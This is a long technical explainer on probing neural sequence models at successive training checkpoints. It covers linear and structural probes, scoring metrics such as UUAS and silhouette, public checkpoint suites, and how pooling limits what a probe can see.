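# Probing a sequence model across training for known structural features

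## What probing a model at several points in training measures

Probing tests what information a neural network holds in its internal vectors, and in what form. A researcher runs a trained network on a set of inputs, collects the vectors it computes, and fits a small separate model, the probe, to recover a known property of each input from these vectors. Repeating the test on copies of the network saved at different points in training gives a series of scores that shows when the property became readable, if it was not readable from the start.

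Sequence models are networks trained to predict missing or next elements of a sequence, such as words, sound frames or amino acids. A language model, the most familiar kind, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using the vectors at other positions. The vector for one position at one layer is a hidden state. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these computations, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step.

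The model is not explicitly taught grammar during this training, but linguists can describe how sentences are organised without using a model. A structural feature is a property that can be described independently of the model in this way, such as a sentence's parse tree, the contact between two amino acids in a folded protein, or the state of the process that generated an artificial string. Part of speech is about the simplest example, where a probe might use a word's hidden state to predict whether the word is a noun.

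At step 0 the model's weights are random, but each item in its vocabulary still has its own fixed vector, and traces of that vector persist through the layers. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn that the vector for "table" goes with "noun" and the vector for "of" does not. Since many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, the probe will score well above chance on an untrained model. It will do worse on "walk", which is a verb in "They walk home" and a noun in "They took a long walk", because the word alone does not determine its part of speech.

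Early in training, the hidden state of "walk" begins to differ consistently between the two sentences, presumably because telling them apart helps the model predict the surrounding words, and the probe's score rises. By the end, the score has usually levelled off. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2020) reports this pattern in ALBERT, a compact language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Its part-of-speech scores rose sharply within the first 100,000 of a million steps and did not improve after that.

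### The linear probe

Most studies of this kind use a linear probe. For the noun question, write *h* for the hidden state, a list of *d* numbers. The probe computes

$$p(\text{noun} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where *w* holds one weight for each of the *d* numbers and *b* is a single constant. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* so that the probe gives high probability to the right labels, or more exactly so that the average of −log *p*(right label) over the training examples is as small as possible. Geometrically, the points where *wᵀh* + *b* = 0 form a flat surface through the space of hidden states, and the probe succeeds if nouns lie on one side of it and other words on the other. With more than two labels the vector *w* becomes a matrix *W* with one row per label:

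$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" for a classifier of this form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, since fitting a probe doesn't change the network's weights. They also pointed out that the fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions.

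The probe has far fewer parameters than the model. The smaller model in *OLMo* (2024), by Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, has about a billion parameters and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a noun probe on one of its layers has 2,049 parameters.

A linear probe's score measures how much of the information about nouns in a hidden state is in a form that a single flat cut can pick out. Alain and Bengio explain why the score doesn't measure the total amount of that information. The model computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and by a standard result in information theory (the data processing inequality), no step of processing can add information about a property of the input. The raw sentence therefore always holds at least as much information about its nouns as any layer does, at any checkpoint. Layers and checkpoints differ in how much of that information a flat cut can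 pick out.

In the formal definition given in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a probe's score depends on the model, the data that trained the model, the probe and the labelled examples. An accuracy of 87.8%, to take Belinkov's example, has no meaning without something to compare it with.

### The steps of a study

A study of a whole training run goes as follows.

1. Choose the labels. For the noun question this means a body of sentences in which linguists, or a reliable tagging program, have marked each word's part of speech. Set some sentences aside as held-out data.
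2. Extract the hidden states. Run one checkpoint over all the sentences with its weights frozen, and store the vector at each position and each layer.
3. Pool, if needed. When the model splits a word into several tokens, or when the label belongs to a whole sentence, some rule has to combine several hidden states into one vector. An average is the usual choice.
4. Fit a probe on the training sentences, normally one for each layer.
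5. Score the probe on the held-out sentences.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at every checkpoint, keeping the sentences, the labels, the split and the probe's settings the same.

Most studies fit a new probe at each checkpoint, because the direction in hidden-state space that marks nouns at one checkpoint may not mark them at the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a probe from one checkpoint loses accuracy on another for this reason.

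Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, one every thousand steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The labelled data were pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "She handed the finished report" and the same words in a faulty order. The study averaged the hidden states over each sentence and fitted a linear probe at each of the 16 layers of every checkpoint, for a total of 592 probes per set of sentence pairs. On pairs that differed in one morally loaded word, mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed after that, though a flat accuracy curve does not show that the hidden states have stopped changing.

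### Decodable, expressed, used

A high probing score supports a narrower claim than "the model knows what a noun is." People often use that phrase for three different findings, and each needs its own evidence.

A feature is *decodable* when a probe can recover it from the hidden states of sentences not used to fit the probe. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a linear probe on BERT, another model that fills in hidden words, identified the hidden word's part of speech, out of 12, for about 84% of words.

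A feature is *expressed* when the model's output reflects it. After "They took a long", a model that expresses the noun category puts most of its probability on nouns. The output can lag behind the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counts trials in which a probe picks the right answer while the model gives that answer less than an even share of the probability.

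A feature is *used* when changing it in the hidden state changes the output in the predicted way. Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions that separate nouns from all other words in BERT's last hidden states, and accuracy at predicting masked words fell only from 56.98% to 55.79%. Deleting random directions instead left accuracy between 56.05% and 56.49%. At that layer, BERT seems to rely very little on the distinction between nouns and other words, even though parts of speech are easy to decode.

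### From finished models to checkpoint suites

The earliest probing studies examined only finished models. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. They trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. A year later Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, to find out how much syntax it had learned without any being built in. Other groups soon applied the test to vectors for whole sentences, and between 2016 and 2019 the literature grew into a large catalogue of what various networks encode, but little of it covered when in training those properties appeared.

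Saphra and Lopez (2018) presented *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* as the first work on the learning dynamics of neural language models. They examined a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries a running state forward, after each of 50 passes through its training text. Their main method was to train separate networks to predict labels such as part of speech, then measure how strongly the language model's hidden states correlated with those of the separate networks. They also tried probes, but found the scores nearly flat across training and judged probes ineffective for this purpose.

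Two years later, Chiang and colleagues returned to linear probes, using them on ALBERT, a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They probed for part of speech, phrase type, which expressions refer to the same thing, and who did what to whom. No public series of checkpoints existed, so they trained the model themselves, which took eight days on a cloud processor and cost around 700 dollars. They chose ALBERT because its layers share one set of parameters, which makes each saved copy small enough to store a thousand of them.

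The phrase "probing across time" comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Probing Across Time* (2021). They retrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints, more closely spaced in the first 12,800 steps. Their grammatical probes were linear classifiers applied to each word. The input was a weighted mixture of all the model's layers, with the mixture weights learned along with the classifier. They ran the same classifiers on random vectors and on GloVe, an older set of static word vectors, for comparison. For grammatical features, 97% of the improvement came in the first fifth of training.

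Each of these teams had to train a model before it could probe anything. Public checkpoint suites removed that step and also allowed some comparisons that require more than one training run.

One such comparison is between runs. Each run starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order, so a late jump in the noun score might be a quirk of one run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in those two sources of chance. They also released 28 checkpoints from each of five runs, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that. Researchers can use these checkpoints to test whether a curve is typical of the training procedure or specific to one run.

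*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained once on each of two versions of the same text collection. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, then steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. The close early spacing matters for features like part of speech, whose scores can rise most of the way before the second checkpoint in a coarser series. Models trained on the same version of the text received it in the same order, and the released tools rebuild the contents of each batch. Researchers can therefore look up exactly what text a model had been trained on by the time a score rose, or restart training from a checkpoint with altered text and see whether the outcome changes.

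Groeneveld and colleagues released hundreds of checkpoints for OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, together with the data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest generation, which has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and intermediate checkpoints from every training stage, including later fine-tuning. Studies now routinely combine suites. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses nine models from four families, with roughly 20 checkpoints from each. This kind of research also requires far less hardware than it used to, and Reblitz-Richardson ran every experiment on one laptop.

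Step numbers are not directly comparable across model suites because the number of tokens per step varies. One step covers 2,097,152 tokens in Pythia and at most 131,072 in the MultiBERTs, so by step 20,000 a Pythia model has trained on at least sixteen times as many tokens as a MultiBERTs model.

### What the time axis adds

Write *s₀* for the probe's held-out score at step 0 and *s_T* for its score at the end of training. The final score is then

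$$s_T = s_0 + (s_T - s_0)$$

where the first term was there before training and the second is the gain. A study of the finished model measures the sum and cannot say how it divides.

A probe can score well on a model that has had no training. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Someone who saw that 98% accuracy only in the trained network would probably have credited all of it to training. Belinkov cites several studies with similar results for language, in which probes recovered a good deal of grammatical information from randomised versions of a model.

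Calculating how much a score changes over training takes only two measurements, one at the start and one at the end. Probing the checkpoints in between also shows the order in which features appear and any declines in score that the endpoints can hide. In ALBERT, the score for identifying who did what to whom peaked at around step 150,000 and then declined slightly.

Probing at several points in training can also reveal a change in how the probe gets its answers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that *inflection*, the form a word takes to mark, for example, tense or number, was easy to decode from Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model throughout training. But the gap between the probe's accuracy on inflection and its accuracy on a comparison task with arbitrary labels, which it can solve only by memorising, grew as training went on. Judged by accuracy on inflection alone, training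 would seem to have contributed almost nothing.

The noun probe has the same difficulty. If it classifies 90% of words correctly at step 0 from the identity of the word alone, whatever the model later learns about context can add at most ten points. Those points come from words like "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. The same two checkpoints could show a much larger gain if the probe were scored only on such words.

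## Choosing the structure to look for and the probe that looks for it

The form of the target largely determines which probe suits it and which score to report. The noun probe is simple because each word has one part-of-speech label. A parse tree consists of links between words, so a probe applied to one word at a time can't recover it. Other targets are quantities, such as the latitude of a named place, or similarities, such as how alike two vowels are.

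| Target | Example | Probe | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per position | Part of speech | Linear classifier | Accuracy, F1 |
| A relation between two positions | A word and the word it attaches to | Pair classifier | Accuracy, precision |
| A tree or graph | A sentence's dependency tree | Structural probe | UUAS, Spearman correlation |
| A continuous quantity | Latitude | Linear regression | R² |
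| Groups of items | Speech sounds, syllables | Discriminant analysis | Silhouette score |
| Similarities between items | Closeness in meaning | Representational similarity analysis | Correlation |

### Labels, pairs and quantities

Accuracy gives more weight to common labels. If 5% of the adjectives in a test set are superlatives, a probe that never predicts "superlative" can still label 95% of the adjectives correctly. The F1 score for "superlative" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's "superlative" predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of real superlatives that it finds). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight, so poor performance on a rare label lowers it noticeably. *Model Internal Sleuthing* uses both accuracy and macro F1, and finds that comparatives and superlatives are the hardest inflections to decode.

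A probe for a relation takes two hidden states as input. The simplest is bilinear and gives the pair (*i*, *j*) the score *hᵢᵀAhⱼ*, where *A* is a learned matrix. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used such a probe to find each word's head, the word it attaches to in the parse tree. A softmax over all the words in the sentence turned the scores into probabilities. On ELMo, an early recurrent model of English text, the probe picked the right head for 89.0% of words.

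Accuracy works there because each word has only one head to find, but it is misleading when the probe classifies every pair separately. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, and its tree links only 19 of them, so a probe that always predicts "not linked" is right 90% of the time. Studies of protein contacts rely on precision, the share of predicted links that are real, because it doesn't reward correct "not linked" predictions.

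For a continuous target *y*, the linear probe drops the softmax and predicts a number, *ŷ* = *wᵀh* + *b*. The usual score compares its squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

For numerical targets, a perfect probe scores 1 and a probe no better than a constant guess scores 0, though the score can fall below zero on held-out data. Such targets include latitude and belief states, which are the probabilities that an ideal observer of an artificial sequence would assign to the possible states of the process that generated it.

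Some quantities need more than one coordinate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists features that earlier studies found in curved arrangements, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle. A regression onto the numbers 1 to 7 would fit this circle badly, because the numbering puts Monday and Sunday farthest apart when they are neighbors on the circle. A regression onto the two coordinates of seven points around a circle could succeed on the same hidden states.

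The definition of the feature can matter as much as the probe. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other. But "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with the turn, which a linear probe cannot do. Someone who used only the black-or-white probe during training would probably have concluded that the model never learned to track the board well.

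### The structural probe

A dependency tree links every word except the root to its head. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, which can differ greatly from their distance in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanies the original paper on the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", where "store" is next to "was", but in the tree "store" is four links from "was" and "chef" is only one.

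These distances contain the whole tree except the direction of its links. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) explains that joining every pair of words at distance 1 recovers the tree, and counting links in the tree recovers the distances. Vectors also have distances between them, so we can check whether the two sets match.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, turned this question into a probe. Hidden states encode much besides syntax, so the raw distances between them are unlikely to match a tree. The probe therefore first applies a linear map *B*, a matrix with *k* rows and *d* columns, and then takes the squared distance:

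$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 = (h_i - h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i - h_j)$$

Fitting the probe means choosing *B* so that these squared distances come as close as possible to the tree distances *d_T* in a set of parsed sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s^2} \sum_{i<j} \left|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\right|$$

Here *n_s* is the number of words in sentence *s*. Long sentences have many more pairs than short ones, so dividing by *n_s*² keeps them from dominating the fit. The probe uses the same *B* for every sentence, so a good score on new sentences means that the model encodes trees consistently.

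Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but they did not establish why. Unsquared distance cannot match the tree distances around any word with three dependents. Each dependent is one step from the word and two steps from the other dependents. In ordinary space, two dependents at those distances must lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, and three dependents cannot all lie opposite one another.

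Squared distance avoids the problem, as Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) show in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Their construction places the root of the tree at the origin and every other word a step of length 1 from its head, with each step at right angles to all the others. Two words *m* links apart in the tree are then *m* perpendicular steps apart, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is *m*. The construction takes *n* − 1 dimensions for *n* words. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a model could approximate this layout without coordinating the directions.

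To extract a tree from a new sentence, the researcher computes the squared distance between every pair of mapped words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link from the tree to a word not yet in it. The links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning fitted a second probe in which the squared length of *Bh* matches a word's depth below the root. The shallower of two linked words is the head.

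Two scores are standard. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of links in the correct tree that also appear in the recovered tree. The distance Spearman score measures, for each word, how well the ranking of the other words by predicted distance correlates with their ranking by true distance. Hewitt and Manning averaged these correlations over sentences of each length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

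### A five-word example

Take the sentence "The dog that barked ran". In its tree, "The" and "barked" attach to "dog", "that" attaches to "barked", and "dog" attaches to "ran". An exact layout would need four dimensions. Suppose that a probe with *k* = 2 maps the five hidden states to these points:

- The: (−1, 0)
- dog: (0, 0)
- that: (0.4, 1.2)
- barked: (1.2, 0.6)
- ran: (0, −1)

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance between points |
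|---|---|---|
| The – dog | 1 | 1.0 |
| The – that | 3 | 3.4 |
| The – barked | 2 | 5.2 |
| The – ran | 2 | 2.0 |
| dog – that | 2 | 1.6 |
| dog – barked | 1 | 1.8 |
| dog – ran | 1 | 1.0 |
| that – barked | 1 | 1.0 |
| that – ran | 3 | 5.0 |
| barked – ran | 2 | 4.0 |

The differences between the last two columns add up to 8.8, so this sentence contributes 8.8 / 25 = 0.352 to the loss.

Prim's algorithm, starting at "dog", first adds the closest words, "The" and "ran", both at 1.0. The shortest remaining link is from "dog" to "that", at 1.6, compared with 1.8 from "dog" to "barked". The algorithm then adds "barked" through "that", at 1.0. The recovered tree has three of the four correct links and wrongly joins "dog" to "that" instead of "barked", for a UUAS of 75%.

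Linking each word to the next, without a model, gives The–dog, dog–that, that–barked and barked–ran. Two of these four links are correct, so the UUAS is 50%. The Spearman score separates the two methods more sharply here, averaging 0.74 over the five words for the probe and 0.13 for the chain of neighbours.

A UUAS of 50% for the chain is close to its score on real text. On a standard test set of newspaper sentences, Hewitt and Manning's chain scored 48.9%, with a Spearman score of 0.58. The structural probe reached 77.0% on ELMo and 82.5% on the larger version of BERT. It also reached 59.8% on word vectors passed through a recurrent layer with random weights, so the part of BERT's score that training must explain is closer to 23 points than to the full 82.5.

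They also varied *k* and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024. Many later studies fix *k* at 64. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses almost the same method, with the same loss, a separate *B* for each layer, and an average over the pieces of any word the model splits.

### What a single tree score hides

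UUAS pools every kind of link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) computed it separately for each of about forty grammatical relations. The probe did very well on links such as the one between a passive verb and its auxiliary ("was eaten"), and badly on links between clauses, such as the one between a main verb and the verb of a "because" clause. Distance in the sentence explains much of the gap. In all five models, recovery fell steeply over the first few words of separation and then levelled off. Relations with more varied heads also scored lower. Frequency doesn't explain the gap, since the two example relations are about equally common in the corpus.

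UUAS could rise a long way across a series of checkpoints just because the probe recovers more short links. Splitting the scores by relation or by distance would show whether it also recovers more long ones.

The choice between UUAS and the Spearman score can reverse a comparison between two probes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the structural probe's distance function *d_B* but changed the loss to make a simple parser. The parser has the same number of parameters, but it only has to make the correct tree the shortest one, not get every pairwise distance right. On a multilingual BERT, it beat the structural probe on UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but scored lower on Spearman in all nine. When they recomputed the distances from the recovered trees, the average difference in Spearman score shrank to 0.0006.

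Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, which parsing researchers already understand well. Hewitt and Manning used the stricter loss because they wanted to test whether the model's geometry reflects the distance between *every* pair of words, and they expected other probes to parse better. UUAS is the more direct measure for the narrower claim that a tree is recoverable. In either case, the researcher should choose the score before looking at the training curves.

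### Linear or larger probes

A linear probe can miss a feature that hidden states hold in a curved or combined form, as the black-or-white probe did in Othello. The usual alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a nonlinear step between two linear maps:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h)\big), \qquad g(z) = \max(0, z)$$

With enough hidden units, an MLP can approximate any continuous function. It will find more than a linear probe does, but it may also compute the feature itself from other information in the hidden states.

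In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, an MLP predicted part of speech with 97.3% accuracy and a linear probe with 97.2%. But the MLP was much better at learning labels assigned to words at random (92.8% against 71.2%), so its accuracy on part of speech is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Cutting the MLP's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on part of speech (97.2%) but lowered its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6%.

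Models that forecast numerical series provide a clearer case of a probe doing the computation. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes for properties such as volatility, which a formula gives directly from the raw numbers. The MLP's score was already at its ceiling at the embedding layer, before any transformer layer. The vectors there are little more than a projection of the input, so the MLP could undo the projection and apply the formula itself. The linear probe improved only after the model's own feed-forward step, a nonlinear calculation applied at each position, so its result identified where the model put volatility into a form that a linear probe could read.

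Larger probes can also recover a feature that researchers thought they had removed. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of molecules and materials, subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from chemical composition. It then probed for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe scored an R² of about −0.003, as expected, but gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 because nonlinear traces of the composition remained.

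Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defend the opposite policy: always use the probe that performs best, whatever its size. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

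*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal probe of the hidden state, and *H_q*(*T* | *R*) is the average of −log *q*(right label) for an actual probe *q*. No probe can do better than the ideal one, so *H*(*T*) − *H_q*(*T* | *R*) is a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, and a deliberately weak probe only makes the estimate too low. This framework does not distinguish between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the structure in the hidden states.

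The argument is sound for mutual information, but mutual information is of little use for tracking changes during training. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's hidden states keep all of the sentence's information about a label, provided that no two words in context share a vector. A network with random weights would almost certainly meet that condition too, so an ideal probe would score the same at step 0 as at the last step. Only a probe that is limited in some way can detect a change. Pimentel and colleagues accept that "ease of extraction" needs a formal definition, which their framework does not supply.

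Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, narrowed the dispute. They showed that information theory supports the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. They also found that the two sides' checks for choosing a probe are nearly equivalent in theory and agree closely in practice.

Linear probes also have a more principled justification than their small size. Two models can produce identical outputs while their last hidden states use different coordinates. Under mild conditions, these coordinates differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, so a family of probes should not favour one coordinate system over the other. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if such a family has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and adding or rescaling its probes always gives another probe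 in the family, then it consists of the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and the structural probe's squared distance is an expression of degree 2. On a task about agreement between words, a small degree-2 probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points in Pythia models of several sizes, measured by the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). The proof covers only the final layer, but the result suggests that researchers who suspect a linear probe is missing something could try a degree-2 probe next.

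The choice between a linear and an MLP probe matters more for some features than for others. For inflection, *Model Internal Sleuthing* found almost no difference in accuracy between the two at any layer. For a word's lemma, its dictionary form, the MLP did better, especially in later layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate but showed the same pattern across layers.

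Syntax is a less settled case. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the structural probe's distance with a nonlinear one that has no extra parameters to learn:

$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

UUAS rose in all six languages, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. Since the number of parameters stayed the same, they concluded that BERT encodes at least some syntax nonlinearly. The new distance had the best Spearman score in only two of the languages, perhaps because its square can never exceed 2, so it cannot tell distant words apart. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) uses a curved space, which fits trees more naturally, and likewise suggests that ordinary distances may underestimate syntax.

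The most informative design for a series of checkpoints probably uses a linear probe as the main measure and a small nonlinear probe for comparison. If the nonlinear score is high from the start and the linear score catches up, training has mostly changed how the information is encoded. With a linear probe alone, the same feature would look newly learned.

### Clustering and similarity measures

Some researchers track training without classifiers. Once a classifier gets nearly everything right, its accuracy can't reflect further change, and Saphra and Lopez had found that probe scores stayed almost flat across training. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) cite that work as their reason for measuring the layout of the hidden states directly. They followed six models trained on spoken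 Dutch.

For categories such as speech sounds and parts of speech, they used linear discriminant analysis. This method finds directions along which the averages of the groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. They then scored the separation along these directions. For one item, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

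$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The silhouette score is the mean over all items. It lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.25 for every item at one checkpoint, and *b* grows to 5 by a later checkpoint while *a* stays the same, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But if a linear boundary already separated the groups at the first checkpoint, a linear classifier would score 100% at both checkpoints.

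For targets without categories, they used representational similarity analysis. This method computes how dissimilar every pair of items in a set is in the model's hidden states, then does the same in a reference space, such as a set of word vectors known to match human judgments of meaning. The score is the correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities. The method has no weights to fit, so it cannot memorise labels.

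Both measures have drawbacks. We can't tell from a silhouette score of 0.3 how many items could be identified from the hidden states. The score can also stay low for groups that are long and close together, even if a flat cut separates them perfectly. Discriminant analysis fits its directions to labels, so it is still a kind of linear probe and also needs held-out data. Representational similarity analysis normally weights each direction in the hidden states in proportion to its spread, so it can miss a feature that occupies a few directions with little variation, even though a linear probe would find it easily.

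The structural probe is a compromise because it compares distances, but only along directions it has learned. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, extended it beyond syntax. For vowels, their target distance was the number of articulatory features on which two vowels differ. For nouns, it was the number of steps between two meanings in WordNet, a graph that links terms to more general ones, such as "cat" to "animal". They left out other parts of speech because a probe could otherwise score well by telling nouns from verbs. They scored every probe by Spearman correlation.

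The WordNet distances between nouns overlap with similarity in sound. Speech models trained on music or environmental sounds scored about as well on WordNet as models trained on English speech. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' scores to sound, because nouns that are close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", can also share a word.

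## How pooling decides what a probe can see

When a label covers several tokens, pooling combines their hidden states into the single vector that the probe classifies. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) write a probe as a pooling function followed by a classifier. The classifier receives only the pooled vector, so it can't recover information that pooling removes.

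### The common rules

Write *h₁*, …, *hₙ* for the hidden states at one layer and *z* for the pooled vector.

| Rule | Pooled vector | Learned with the probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$ | No |
| Max | $z_c = \max_i h_{i,c}$ for each coordinate $c$ | No |
| Last-token | $z = h_n$ | No |
| First-token or CLS | $z = h_1$ | No |
| Span | $z = \frac{1}{\lvert A \rvert}\sum_{i \in A} h_i$ | No |
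| Attention | $z = \sum_i a_i h_i$, with $a_i = e^{q^\top h_i} / \sum_j e^{q^\top h_j}$ | Yes, the query $q$ |

CLS is a special token that BERT's software puts at the start of every input. In span pooling, *A* is the set of positions that make up the labelled unit, such as the three pieces of one long word. Max pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, so its result can combine numbers from many positions and match none of the hidden states.

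Attention pooling gives more weight to positions whose hidden states match the query. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits the query jointly with the classifier. On a model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers, fitting the query roughly doubles the number of parameters in a noun probe. Because the query is part of the probe, refitting the probe at each checkpoint also refits the pooling. The probe might take most of its input from the subject at one checkpoint and from the full stop at the next, and the score would not show the change.

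### Averaging vectors and averaging scores

For a linear probe, the score of the mean vector equals the mean of the scores at the separate positions:

$$w^\top \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w^\top h_i + b\big)$$

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* computes mean pooling in the second form, scoring each token and then averaging the scores, so a researcher can also plot the token scores over the text. The two forms give the same result for a linear probe's scores before the sigmoid. The results differ if you average the probabilities instead, or if you use an MLP probe, because its nonlinear step doesn't preserve averages.

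The equality does not determine how to choose *w*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats choosing *w* and pooling as separate steps. One of its variants estimates a direction from last-token states, then takes the highest score along that fixed direction anywhere in the text. Another re-estimates the direction from averaged states. Hidden states in the middle of a text have their own class averages and spread, so the best direction at the last token may not be the best one elsewhere. A comparison between two pooling rules can therefore be partly a comparison between two directions.

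### What an average keeps

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that, with suitable item vectors, a sum over a collection preserves the exact number of each item, a mean preserves only the proportions, and a maximum preserves only which items occur. The strings "ab" and "abb" have different means but the same maximum, while "ab" and "aabb" have the same mean and the same maximum. Because the mean preserves proportions, a linear probe can estimate the share of nouns in a sentence from its mean vector if a single direction marks nouns at every position. If every input has the same length, the proportions also determine the counts.

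Averaging hidden states discards their order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words. At the embedding layer, where each word has a fixed vector, their means are identical, so no probe can tell them apart. Adding a vector for each position doesn't help, because both sums then include the same five position vectors. In higher layers, the hidden state of "dog" as subject can differ from that of "dog" as object, and the difference can remain in the mean. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separated sentences from scrambled copies using averaged hidden states, so the layers above the embeddings must have put information about order into the individual states, though layers with random weights can do some of this too.

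Pairings are easier to lose than order. Suppose a model reads "a red cube and a blue ball" and adds a "red" vector to the hidden state of "cube" and a "blue" vector to that of "ball". Swapping the colours leaves the total unchanged:

$$(\text{cube} + \text{red}) + (\text{ball} + \text{blue}) = (\text{cube} + \text{blue}) + (\text{ball} + \text{red})$$

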